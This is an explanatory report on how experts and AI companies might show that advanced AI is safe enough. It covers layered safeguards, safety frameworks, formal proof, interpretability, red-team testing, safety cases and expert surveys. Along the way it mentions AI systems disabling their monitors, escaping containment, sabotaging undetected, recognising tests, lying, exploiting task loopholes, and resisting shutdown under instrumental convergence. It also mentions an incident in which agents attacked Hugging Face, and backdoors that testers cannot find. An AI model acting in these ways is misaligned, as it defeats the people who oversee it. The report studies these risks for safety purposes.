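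No single safeguard is reliable enough, so developers use several in sequence, an approach known as defence in depth. In October 2024, Anthropic planned four layers against misuse: access controls, real-time filters, slower but closer monitoring, and a procedure for detecting and fixing successful attacks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) extends this approach from research through internal use to public release.

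Layered safeguards can be very effective. If five safeguards each miss 10 per cent of attacks, and the misses are independent, an attack gets past all five with probability 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that an attack exploits a weakness common to all five, the probability rises to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00001, or about 1 in 100. The shared weakness makes a successful attack about a thousand times more likely and accounts for nearly all of the remaining risk.

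The developer could easily miss this, because tests of each safeguard on its own would show a failure rate of about 11 per cent instead of 10. Adding a sixth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly change the result, although it would make the system ten times safer if failures were independent. To support a figure near 1 in 100,000 again, the developer has to show that shared weaknesses are about that rare. By the rule of three, that takes about 300,000 trials of all the safeguards working together without a failure, against attacks as varied as the real ones.

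A model that can break out of its container may also be able to disable the software that monitors it, so skill at hacking could defeat both defences. A developer's mistaken belief about a model can also weaken several defences at once, because developers decide how many to use according to how dangerous they think the model is. At OpenAI, the testers had deliberately reduced some of the safeguards, the company had left the monitoring off because it underestimated the model, and the remaining controls failed. Anyone who had estimated the overall risk by multiplying the failure rates of these three defences would have assumed that all three were working.

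### The same evidence under different standards

Governments can agree on flawless evidence about risk and still disagree about whether precautions are sufficient, because they may tolerate different levels of risk. Suppose experts agree that an AI project has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, but they cannot show that the chance is any lower. A government that tolerates a 1 in 100 chance per year can approve the project, but a government that applies the limit Tegmark cites for reactor meltdowns, one in 10,000 years, has to refuse until the experts can support a figure ten times lower.

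The standard also has to specify the period and the number of projects it covers. A risk of 1 in 1,000 a year adds up to about 5 per cent over fifty years. If ten independent projects each carry that risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe in fifty years is about 39 per cent. A regulator who approved each project separately, on evidence that every expert accepted, could permit a total risk that nobody would have agreed to.

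The companies' own standards describe acceptable risk without giving a probability. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic wants to keep catastrophic risks, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, "reliably low".

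Both companies also let their standards depend on what competitors do. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, provided this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and OpenAI stays more protective than the rival. Anthropic may justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to risks that others are already creating. This reasoning is understandable for a company that cannot control its rivals, but it makes less sense for a regulator that can restrain all of them. Experts advising the regulator should not treat a company's decision to release a model as evidence that the total risk is acceptable.

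### What AI companies' safety frameworks claim

Companies' safety frameworks are the most developed lists of precautions now in use. A company that releases a model once it has met its own conditions is treating them as enough for that decision. But experts could endorse a current framework without agreeing that advanced AI can be developed safely, because the frameworks are much narrower than that claim.

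Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability, each with a High and a Critical level: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until an internal advisory group has reviewed the safeguards and the company's leadership has made a decision. The framework's section on this review is headed "Safeguard sufficiency", but the group assesses only whether the safeguards are enough for one proposed deployment, against the risks in those three categories. OpenAI also warns that its examples of safeguards are illustrative and shouldn't be read as a definitive checklist.

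The way OpenAI chooses its categories also means it can't claim that they cover every danger. It tracks a danger only if, among other things, somebody can measure the capability behind it. It puts several less well understood dangers, including models that undermine their own safeguards and models that copy themselves and resist shutdown, on a separate list for further research. This is a sensible way for a company to divide its attention, but experts judging whether the precautions were sufficient would also have to consider the dangers that nobody knew how to measure.

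The 2025 framework specifies no safeguards for the Critical level and instead tells OpenAI to stop development until it has specified some. Less than a year and a half later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach that level in cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, but Constantin reports that by August the company was rewriting it because it no longer fitted the systems under development. An expert who had endorsed the framework's conditions in 2025 as sufficient for advanced AI in general would have been wrong, because they were adequate for only one generation of models.

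Anthropic once claimed that its safety measures would be sufficient, at least for its own models, but it now claims less. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the company's original 2023 policy set out the measures required to keep catastrophic risk acceptable at each level of capability, and the company committed to pausing if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels".

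Anthropic dropped it in February 2026, mainly because the total risk depends on every developer, and no company can keep that risk acceptable by managing only its own models. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it describes as "what it would take" to keep catastrophic risks reliably low. Those recommendations come closer to a sufficient condition than anything in OpenAI's framework. However, under most of them, a developer "should make a strong argument" for some conclusion, such as that its AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. They don't specify how the developer should establish that conclusion. Anthropic says it cannot yet give highly specific detail about which measures "will be needed to achieve safety", and that the policy is "not designed to be comprehensive".

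The two companies' lists also differ from each other. OpenAI has a tracked category for cybersecurity, but Anthropic's table of thresholds has no separate entry for it. Anthropic has an entry for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, whereas OpenAI treats misalignment mainly as one way the harms in its three categories could occur. The companies may partly be classifying the same risks differently, but it is hard to see how experts could call either list complete until someone has worked out how the two correspond.

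In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, presented at a workshop in July 2026, Finke encourages companies to develop their existing necessary conditions for releasing current models into sufficient ones. These could serve as *relaxation conditions*, which loosen an agreement's limits once they are met. He considers mathematical guarantees, resistance to attack and a full account of a model's internal workings, and says that none would be completely sufficient in isolation. He does not claim to have sufficient conditions himself.

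The request is reasonable because the companies know more than anyone about where their safeguards are weak. But meeting it would take much more than tightening the existing rules. A company would have to cover models that do not exist yet, include dangers it does not currently track, and state how much risk would remain. Outsiders would have to be able to check the result. Finke also expects businesses with money at stake to try hard to satisfy a relaxation condition whatever its intent, so the condition would have to remain a good sign of safety even when developers were deliberately trying to meet it.

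Companies have moved towards shared standards since then, but not as far as Finke wants. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, support limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI describes its proposal for shared safety standards as a starting point, which is also a fair description of most lists of necessary conditions.

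### Whether developers can learn from failure instead

An engineer might object that this asks too much, because no industry proves that its products are absolutely safe. Engineers state how much risk remains, decide whether it is tolerable, and improve the design when something goes wrong. Developers can support such decisions with structured arguments called safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as showing that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". OpenAI takes a similar view of policy in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. It wants governments to establish the safeguards that already have consensus, learn from experience and strengthen the rules as AI improves, rather than delay good safeguards while seeking perfect ones.

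The objection succeeds against anyone who demands certainty, but experts still have to say how complete their list of routes to catastrophe is. Any estimate of the remaining risk has to include the routes that are not on the list, even if that part of the estimate is uncertain. Suppose the known routes add up to a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, and the experts' best guess for unknown routes is 1 in 1,000. The total is then about 1 in 1,000, and better safeguards on the known routes would barely reduce it. A regulator who saw only the first figure would think the project was about a hundred times safer than it was.

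Most industries bring that second figure down by learning from failure, and this has worked for AI too. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began requiring a new form of monitoring when training its most capable models by reinforcement learning. According to Constantin, the system samples every token, the small unit of text that a model reads or writes, and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. It adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power required. OpenAI might not have accepted the extra computation if the danger had remained hypothetical.

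This method depends on someone still being able to make the correction. An airline can ground its fleet after a crash. But if an engineered pathogen has spread around the world, or an AI system has taken control of the infrastructure people would need to stop it, the lesson comes too late to be of much use. OpenAI recognises this difference in its *Preparedness Framework*, which tracks a danger only if the harm would be immediate or there would be no feasible way to remedy it. The company also accepts that new kinds of danger may require significant safeguards against harms that have never happened.

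Much therefore depends on whether small failures come before large ones and have the same causes. The Hugging Face attack suggests that some do, since it revealed weaknesses that a more capable model could have exploited with far worse results. Deception is the main reason for doubt. Anthropic notes that irreversible sabotage by an AI system would generally go unnoticed, and nobody can learn from an incident they don't know about. For the same reason, a lack of known incidents would be weak evidence of safety. Finke adds that if an agreement had restricted AI development, a lack of incidents would not show that development would stay safe without the restrictions.

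The speed of AI development also matters. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement includes AI that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks. The company announced the rewrite of its framework on 18 August 2026 and published its initial guidelines for safety cases in training almost six weeks later, on 28 September. At a pace of one generation every four weeks, at least one new generation would have arrived between the announcement and the guidelines.

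Experts could make sufficiency easier to show by treating reversible and irreversible harms differently. Where a failure would be limited, visible and reversible, developers could release a system, watch it closely and correct mistakes without having to foresee every problem. Experts would then need to show that the safety measures are complete only for irreversible harms. That is more manageable, though they would have to decide in advance which failures are reversible. OpenAI was able to recover from the attack on Hugging Face, but the takeover of internet infrastructure that Amodei fears could be much harder to reverse.

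## Which conditions have been proposed as sufficient, and how far does each get?

No condition is generally accepted as sufficient for developing advanced AI safely, but researchers have proposed several that go well beyond the precautions most of them already support. A developer might have to prove mathematically that a system is safe, explain everything that happens inside it, show that determined attackers cannot misuse it, persuade reviewers with a structured argument, or wait until the field has years of success behind it. Meeting any of these conditions would be a considerable achievement, but each would be sufficient only if nobody had left out anything important.

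### Mathematical proof

The boldest proposal is that developers should prove their systems safe, much as mathematicians prove theorems. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that nothing else can guarantee control of AI that matches or exceeds human ability. No machine, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. Checking a proof is also far easier than finding one, so an AI system that nobody trusts could write the proof and a simple program that people do trust could check it. Their plan works roughly as follows:

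1. AI finds a way of doing something useful, usually by training a neural network.
2. People, with help from AI, write a *specification*, a formal statement of what the finished program must and must not do.
3. AI writes a program that does the job and proves that it meets the specification. The proof travels with the program.
4. Computer chips check the proof and will not run a program that lacks one.

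Tegmark and Omohundro think the inner workings of language models are too messy to verify, so the finished program would generally not be a neural network. In their example, a terrorist group that wants to release an engineered virus would need software to design the virus, chips to run the software and a machine to synthesise the DNA, and none of these would work without a proof of safety.

A larger group that included Bengio, Russell and Tegmark developed the idea into a family of methods. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, combine three components:

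- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that other people can audit.

In automated drug research, for example, the specification could limit how harmful a proposed molecule may be. The world model would predict what the molecule does to the body, and the verifier would approve only molecules it could show to be within the limit. The guarantee can be an upper bound on the probability of harm, which a regulator could compare with a chosen standard.

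Critics mostly attack the world model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers formally verified that bugs would not make the software on the Perseverance Mars lander fail, but they proved nothing about whether the lander would reach the surface intact. By one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave about four-fifths of it.

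Dickson thinks that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating a human body for years, but the leading simulation of 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. A comment on the essay fairly objects that the advocates also describe something much narrower, such as a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a synthesiser may well be achievable, but it would protect people only from those pathogens.

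Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that using a world model shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the model may be wrong and show how to allow for it. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a system proven to meet the specification for *n* steps in the model will meet it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps and an ε of 1 in 10,000, that probability is about 90 per cent. To bring the maximum chance of failure down to 1 in 10,000 over the same number of steps, ε would have to be about 1 in 10 million. Even with a flawless proof, somebody would still have to estimate ε from evidence about the world.

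Nora Ammann, another author of the 2024 paper, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the world model has to be sound, which is easier than being exact. For example, a model can be right that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. Engineers can also add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with events, and a simpler backup system that takes over when they don't match.

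This answer works well for a power grid or an aircraft, but it is harder to apply to people. A model that allowed for everything a person might do would be sound, but the verifier could then approve almost nothing, because people can use almost any useful information to do harm. A narrower model would let the verifier approve more, but it might be wrong. One commenter asked Ammann how anybody could write a sound model of human psychology, or a specification that forbids AI from exploiting it. In the same discussion, Hatfield-Dodds called the programme "vaporware" and complained that its advocates use closed, well-understood settings to argue that it is feasible, but powerful AI to argue that it is important. Ammann claims only that the approach deserves serious investment, not that it would deal with every risk from AI.

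Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, go further than these critics and prove that safety, trust and general intelligence are incompatible under very strict definitions. They define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, and a generally intelligent system as one that always matches or exceeds human ability. The result would not apply if a regulator accepted a small risk, or a system that fails at a few things people can do.

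### Whether better theorem provers change the outlook

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro thought the two really hard parts of their plan were writing the code and proving it correct. AI has since become very good at both. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. Anthropic has used AI to produce a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

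Ordinary software has benefited too. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET, the researchers automatically converted the libraries' existing tests into specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the programs fail. The proofs came to about 180 million lines in total, with some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. Work of this kind used to take experts years.

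These advances make a large part of the 2023 plan realistic, but they help much less with the part that critics attacked. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, shows how easily a formal statement can go wrong. Someone might state Fermat's Last Theorem by writing that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, so the statement is false when *a*, *b* and *c* are all zero. People would notice that mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a correct proof of it.

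According to Xena, the Lean code for about 38 of the 290 papers does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, and readers who know Lean can usually tell when the theorem is missing, though this sometimes takes a lot of reading. The company Axiom recently had its AI prove the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, and the definitions needed to state it take up about 5,600 lines.

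A safety specification is harder to check than either theorem. Mathematicians agree on what Fermat's Last Theorem means, but nobody has a definition of harm that covers everything a general-purpose AI system might do. The 123 libraries were a favourable case because they were small and because it is fairly easy to define what it means for a program to crash or misuse memory. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and Hatfield-Dodds considers even a small model far too large for verification tools. He gave his talk before the advances of 2026, so the limit on size may be temporary, but somebody would still have to specify what a more powerful prover should prove.

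The main public programme for guaranteed safe AI has changed its aims. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began Safeguarded AI in 2024, partly to build consensus that powerful AI should reach the world only through a verified "gatekeeper". ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), by the programme's then director, Dalrymple, argued that AI had advanced too fast for it to make sense to keep funding specialised systems to use the programme's tools. By May 2026, Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now develops tools for verifying software and hardware, beginning with cybersecurity. Ammann expects trust to depend more on specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce, and wants people to have better ways to audit those specifications and assumptions.

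Proof is excellent evidence about the parts of a system that people can describe precisely. Verified software might have helped OpenAI contain the agents that attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. But no one is close to proving that a general-purpose AI system will not cause a catastrophe, and a shortage of people or machines that can write proofs is no longer the main obstacle.

### A complete explanation of the model

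Developers train a neural network without deciding how it will work, and they can't tell from its weights why it produces a given output. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no one could say with any certainty why an AI system had made a particular choice. Researchers in *interpretability* try to explain such choices by working out what goes on inside a model.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke suggests that an agreement could require that researchers be able to explain the outputs of at least one AI model above some level of capability. The explanation would follow an agenda that Chris Olah of Anthropic outlined in 2023. Olah hoped to list the distinct concepts, or *features*, that make up a model's computation. Researchers would find every feature, describe when each one becomes active, and show that together the features explain the model's outputs.

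A complete explanation of a model would cover inputs nobody had tried, which testing cannot do. If researchers had a full list of the model's features and none could lead to sabotage, they would have a reason to expect no sabotage on any input. This would largely solve the problem of models that recognise tests, because researchers would no longer rely on behaviour alone.

This approach works only if the list of features is complete. If the known features account for 99 per cent of a model's behaviour, the other 1 per cent may be noise, or it may include the rare behaviour that matters most. Harmless features might also combine in harmful ways, and a model with a million features has about 500 billion pairs to consider. Finke says that researchers have no agreed, precise test of whether an explanation is good enough. Even a perfect explanation of a model would not prevent people from misusing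 it.

Anthropic's interpretability team moved away from this aim in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey explains that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult and that the team will concentrate on safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text has been easier. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that do this, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

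A complete explanation may still be possible despite this decision, because an 18-month horizon excludes many projects that might succeed in ten years. A team that expects dangerous systems soon has good reason to adopt such a horizon. But a regulator should not expect a complete explanation soon, and partial tools cannot take its place. A monitor can reveal that a model is planning to deceive its users, which is important to know, but when it finds nothing, such a plan may still lie in the part of the model that the tool doesn't translate.

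The difficulty also affects the case for mathematical proof. Tegmark and Omohundro hoped that interpretability would turn neural networks into ordinary code, which AI could then verify. They also suggested that AI could write the code directly, which would avoid the problem. But Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If he is right, companies would have a strong incentive to keep using systems that nobody can verify.

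### Resistance to determined testers

A regulator could also test whether anyone can make a model do harm, without examining how it works. Finke describes a condition of this kind, in which skilled testers with a good incentive to succeed would spend a fixed amount of time trying to get harmful output from any model above a stated level of capability. The model would have to produce none.

The organisers would choose a set of forbidden requests, recruit the testers, reward them for success and count the failures. This is probably the easiest of the five conditions to apply. Governments that distrust each other could send their own testers and see the results for themselves, as long as they agreed beforehand which outputs counted as harmful.

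Experts would also have to agree on what counts as passing. After the 3,000 hours of testing that Finke describes, the model would have passed under a rule that no single person may defeat all ten test cases, but failed under the stricter rule that Finke proposes. A regulator who chose the lenient rule would have looked mistaken within days, because people in the later open challenge defeated all ten. Finke credits the experiment to Zou and colleagues (2025), although its figures closely resemble those Anthropic published that year for a test of its own filters.

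Under the stricter rule, the regulator would still rely on the testers' skill. Dalrymple and colleagues note that users found ways around the precautions in OpenAI's ChatGPT within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. In a more extreme case they mention, someone with access to a model during training could plant a hidden weakness that testers have practically no chance of finding, however many hours they spend, unless they know what triggers it.

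People who attack a model next year will have better AI to help them than this year's testers had, so a pass would need an expiry date. The regulator would also need a way to withdraw a model that no longer met the condition, which is impossible once a developer has published the weights for anyone to copy.

A model that passed every such test might still be dangerous, because testers ask for something harmful and see whether they get it. A model with harmful aims of its own could refuse all these requests and still act on those aims later. The condition is therefore mainly about misuse, and at least one leading developer, Anthropic, evidently thinks its own defences fall short. Amodei said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

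### Safety cases

A safety case can include proofs, explanations and test results as evidence. It consists of a main claim about how safe a system is, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. Suppose a company wants to let its staff use a new model for research. A very simple case might look like this:

- The main claim is that, over the next year, the model has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of copying itself to computers outside the company.
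- The argument is that the model could get out only through the network, through a member of staff or through code that it writes, and that the company has made each of these unlikely enough.
- The evidence about the network is a proof that the firewall blocks unauthorised connections, together with the results of attempts to get past it.
- The evidence about staff comes from exercises in which testers try to persuade employees to move files.
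- The evidence about code comes from checking how often reviewers catch harmful programs that testers have planted.

The completeness claim is in the word "only". If the model could also escape through a supplier's maintenance account, the main claim could be false even if all the evidence were sound.

Engineers have long used safety cases for hazards such as nuclear plants. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, adapts them to advanced AI and sets out four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it to be safe. The first argument is the simplest, but it gets harder to make as systems become more capable, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4.6.

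Unlike the other proposals, a safety case doesn't commit anyone to a particular kind of evidence. This flexibility would be useful in a long-lasting agreement, because developers could present new kinds of evidence as the science improved. But it also means a rule requiring a safety case has little content until somebody decides what makes one good.

Small doubts about each step of a long argument also add up. Suppose a case has 20 essential steps, and reviewers are 99 per cent confident in each. If their doubts about the steps are independent, they should be only about 82 per cent confident in the whole argument. If the argument shows a risk of 1 in 10,000, but the risk would be 1 in 100 if any step were wrong, the reviewers' overall estimate should be about 1 in 500. A developer that reports only the 1 in 10,000 figure leaves out the chance that its reasoning is wrong.

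The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. A British inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found something similar after a Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The people responsible for the aircraft's safety case had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they missed the hazard that destroyed it.

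Much therefore depends on who reviews the case. Clymer and colleagues recommend that reviewers also consider a *risk case*, which argues that the system is dangerous. This would give somebody a reason to look for the missing maintenance account. Ammann notes that a regulator who accepts a company's safety case also needs good reason to believe that a proof applies to the system in question rather than a different one.

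OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* announced in November 2026 that the company had introduced safety cases and would require a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and again before release. This is progress because the company now has to write down why it thinks a system is safe. But an internal review like the one in its 2025 framework would not satisfy Tegmark's demand for independent experts, who would need to see the evidence and be able to reject the case.

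### A track record

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and colleagues work, wants the alignment field to have years of success before anyone builds superintelligence. Researchers would have to apply their methods to one system after another and show that the systems reliably did what people intended. The record would be most convincing if researchers predicted the results in advance and outsiders checked them, because a success is easy to explain afterward.

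Unlike the other proposals, a long record of use can reveal dangers nobody thought to list. A specification or safety case covers only what its writers had in mind. If unexpected failures become rarer over many years and many systems, researchers have some evidence that few serious ones remain.

The field has hardly begun to build such a record. Scher and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that developers could not reliably stop their models from lying to users or exploiting loopholes in their tasks, and that attackers could still get around the safeguards fairly easily. They took these failures as evidence that developers were not on track to solve the much harder problems. The attack on Hugging Face the following summer made the record worse.

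Scher and colleagues themselves raise the main objection to relying on past success. They expect far tougher alignment problems to appear only at advanced capability levels, where people would be unable to recover from a failure. A weak system may behave well because it has no chance of getting away with misbehaving. A stronger one may have that chance, and its earlier good behaviour would not show what it would do.

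The agreement they propose makes this objection more serious. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. It would also restrict research on better algorithms, which could make the permitted systems more capable. Researchers could spend decades building a record under these limits, and nearly all of it would concern systems far weaker than superintelligence. Without limits, companies might replace their models so quickly that most of a ten-year record would concern systems no longer in use.

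Years without a catastrophe also provide little statistical evidence of safety on their own. If each year counts as one independent trial, ten such years show with 95 per cent confidence only that the yearly risk is below about 26 per cent. Researchers could get stronger evidence by counting every system and near miss, but systems that share training methods may fail for the same reasons, so they are not independent trials.

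Other fields have used theory to go beyond their experience. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. With a good theory of loads and materials, an engineer can use experience with short bridges to design a longer one. AI researchers would need a comparable theory of how alignment changes with capability. They could test it by increasing capability in small steps and predicting each result beforehand, though a system that rapidly improved itself might skip many of those steps.

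### What each proposal must not leave out

The five proposals need different completeness claims, and some of these are easier to check than others.

| Proposal | What it could show | Completeness claim it needs | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | The system meets its specification, according to a world model | The specification includes every unacceptable effect, and the world model includes every way the system could cause one | Feasible for some ordinary software, but nobody has an adequate specification for general-purpose AI |
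| Complete explanation | Known features account for the model's outputs | Researchers have found every feature and every combination that could lead to a catastrophe | Anthropic's team has turned to partial tools that may help sooner |
| Resistance to testers | Skilled people failed to obtain harmful output | The tests include every serious kind of misuse, and the testers tried everything that attackers will try | An open challenge defeated safeguards that had held up better in closed testing |
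| Safety case | A claim about risk follows from the evidence | The argument includes every serious harm and every route to it | OpenAI has introduced safety cases, but there is no agreed standard for judging them |
| Track record | Alignment methods worked on earlier systems | More capable systems will not fail in ways that the methods cannot handle | Recent failures leave little record to build on |

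Combining the proposals would help where one covers what another misses. A regulator could require a developer to submit a safety case that includes a proof that the software confining the model works, results from tests that try to misuse the model, and a record of successful predictions about alignment. Reviewers would have several independent reasons for confidence, but they would still have to decide whether the combination covered every serious route to harm.

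A safety technique also gives no protection against a developer who doesn't use it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that technical solutions are not enough unless developers adopt them everywhere. Of the five proposals, only Tegmark and Omohundro's addresses this problem technically, with chips that will not run unproven code. Every maker of sufficiently powerful chips would have to take part.

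## Why do informed experts disagree about the risk, and what has changed their minds?

Informed experts disagree about the risk from AI mostly because they expect different things to happen, and discussion has done little to narrow the disagreement. In the most thorough attempt so far, two opposed groups spent eight weeks studying each other's reasons and ended almost as far apart as they began. Experts have changed their minds more in response to events, but mainly about how fast AI is improving rather than whether anyone can keep far more capable systems under control. If a ban were to last until scientists agreed on safety, its end would depend on the question of control.

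Evidence can in principle settle disputes about what will happen, but not disputes about values. *Why They Disagree* (2025) compares the arguments of leading optimists and pessimists on the Lex Fridman podcast and concludes that they differ more in their forecasts and their accounts of cause and effect than in their morals. The paper acknowledges that people may not reveal on a podcast what really convinced them, but it interprets the eight-week study as showing the same pattern.

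### Tool or agent

Severin Field surveyed experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* to find out which beliefs lie behind their views of the risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, about a sixth worked in industry and about a tenth were AI safety researchers.

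The experts' answers to nine statements tended to fall into two clusters. Those in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They expected future systems to have no goals of their own, believed people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, and thought others exaggerated the danger. Those in the second saw advanced AI as an agent that might resist control, and they expected it to develop drives towards self-preservation. The first group also wanted AGI sooner than the second did.

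About 78 per cent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so the consensus is weaker than it seems. The two figures add up to more than 100 per cent, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements, which is consistent if they think the risks deserve attention but get too much of it.

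Field also asked about *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different aims would pursue some of the same intermediate goals. A system whose aim is to prove theorems can't do so if someone switches it off, and it could prove more with more computers, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire computers. The same is true of a system whose aim is to make money. If the idea is right, an AI could become dangerous without anyone giving it a hostile aim.

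In Field's detailed results, 21 per cent of respondents knew the idea well or fairly well, about 16 per cent knew a little about it, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard of it. Field understates this awareness in the abstract, writing that only 21 per cent had heard of the idea. People who knew it tended to worry more, and Field infers that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research.

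That may be so, but the survey can't establish it. Experts may worry because they have read the literature, or they may have read it because they were already worried. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was also weak, at −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief. Some of the correlation probably comes from the ten or so safety researchers in the sample, who knew the vocabulary and were by far the most worried. Even a strong correlation between knowing a field's vocabulary and believing its claims would not show that the claims are right, since people who can read a horoscope are probably also more inclined than others to believe in astrology.

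Field ran a small experiment that might have helped separate these explanations. Respondents each read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, including one by Stuart Russell about alignment, and the fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. But it does suggest that a short reading won't greatly change many experts' opinions.

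### Inside and outside the companies

Where people work also seems to matter. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and leading American universities. Twenty of the 25 ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most of them thought it would make every other danger arrive sooner and leave less time to respond.

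The figure of 20 out of 25 probably overstates concern among AI researchers generally, because the interviewers found many of the 182 people they invited through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, and others through personal contacts.

The interviewees in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) agreed much less about how soon AI would automate research, or whether it would need a conceptual breakthrough to do so. Of the 21 who gave a clear view, 12 expected current trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. Others thought AI still lacked something essential, such as the judgement to tell a promising idea from a mediocre one. Sixteen interviewees expressed doubt at some point about whether improvements would build on each other fast enough to run away, but only two clearly rejected recursive self-improvement.

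Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The interviewees offered Field three explanations: believers leave universities to join the companies, company researchers have seen sceptical predictions repeatedly fail, and the companies have investors to impress. If the failed predictions are the main reason, the company researchers are better informed, but if the main reason is who joins the companies or the need to impress investors, their confidence is weaker evidence. The interviews can't show which explanation is right, and academics are under pressure too. One interviewee said that raising such scenarios in a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

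The gap could widen if companies keep models that can do AI research for their own use, as half of the 20 interviewees who addressed the question expected. Outside experts would then have to form opinions about systems they had never seen.

Field and colleagues also found the group divided over *red lines*, limits that should trigger a strong response from governments or developers when AI crosses them. Interviewees pointed out that a precise limit, such as a score on a test, is easier to enforce than a vague one but corresponds less well to the danger. One former employee of a leading company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A precise condition for lifting a ban has a similar problem, because developers may meet it without making anything safe. Almost all the interviewees, however, favoured more transparency.

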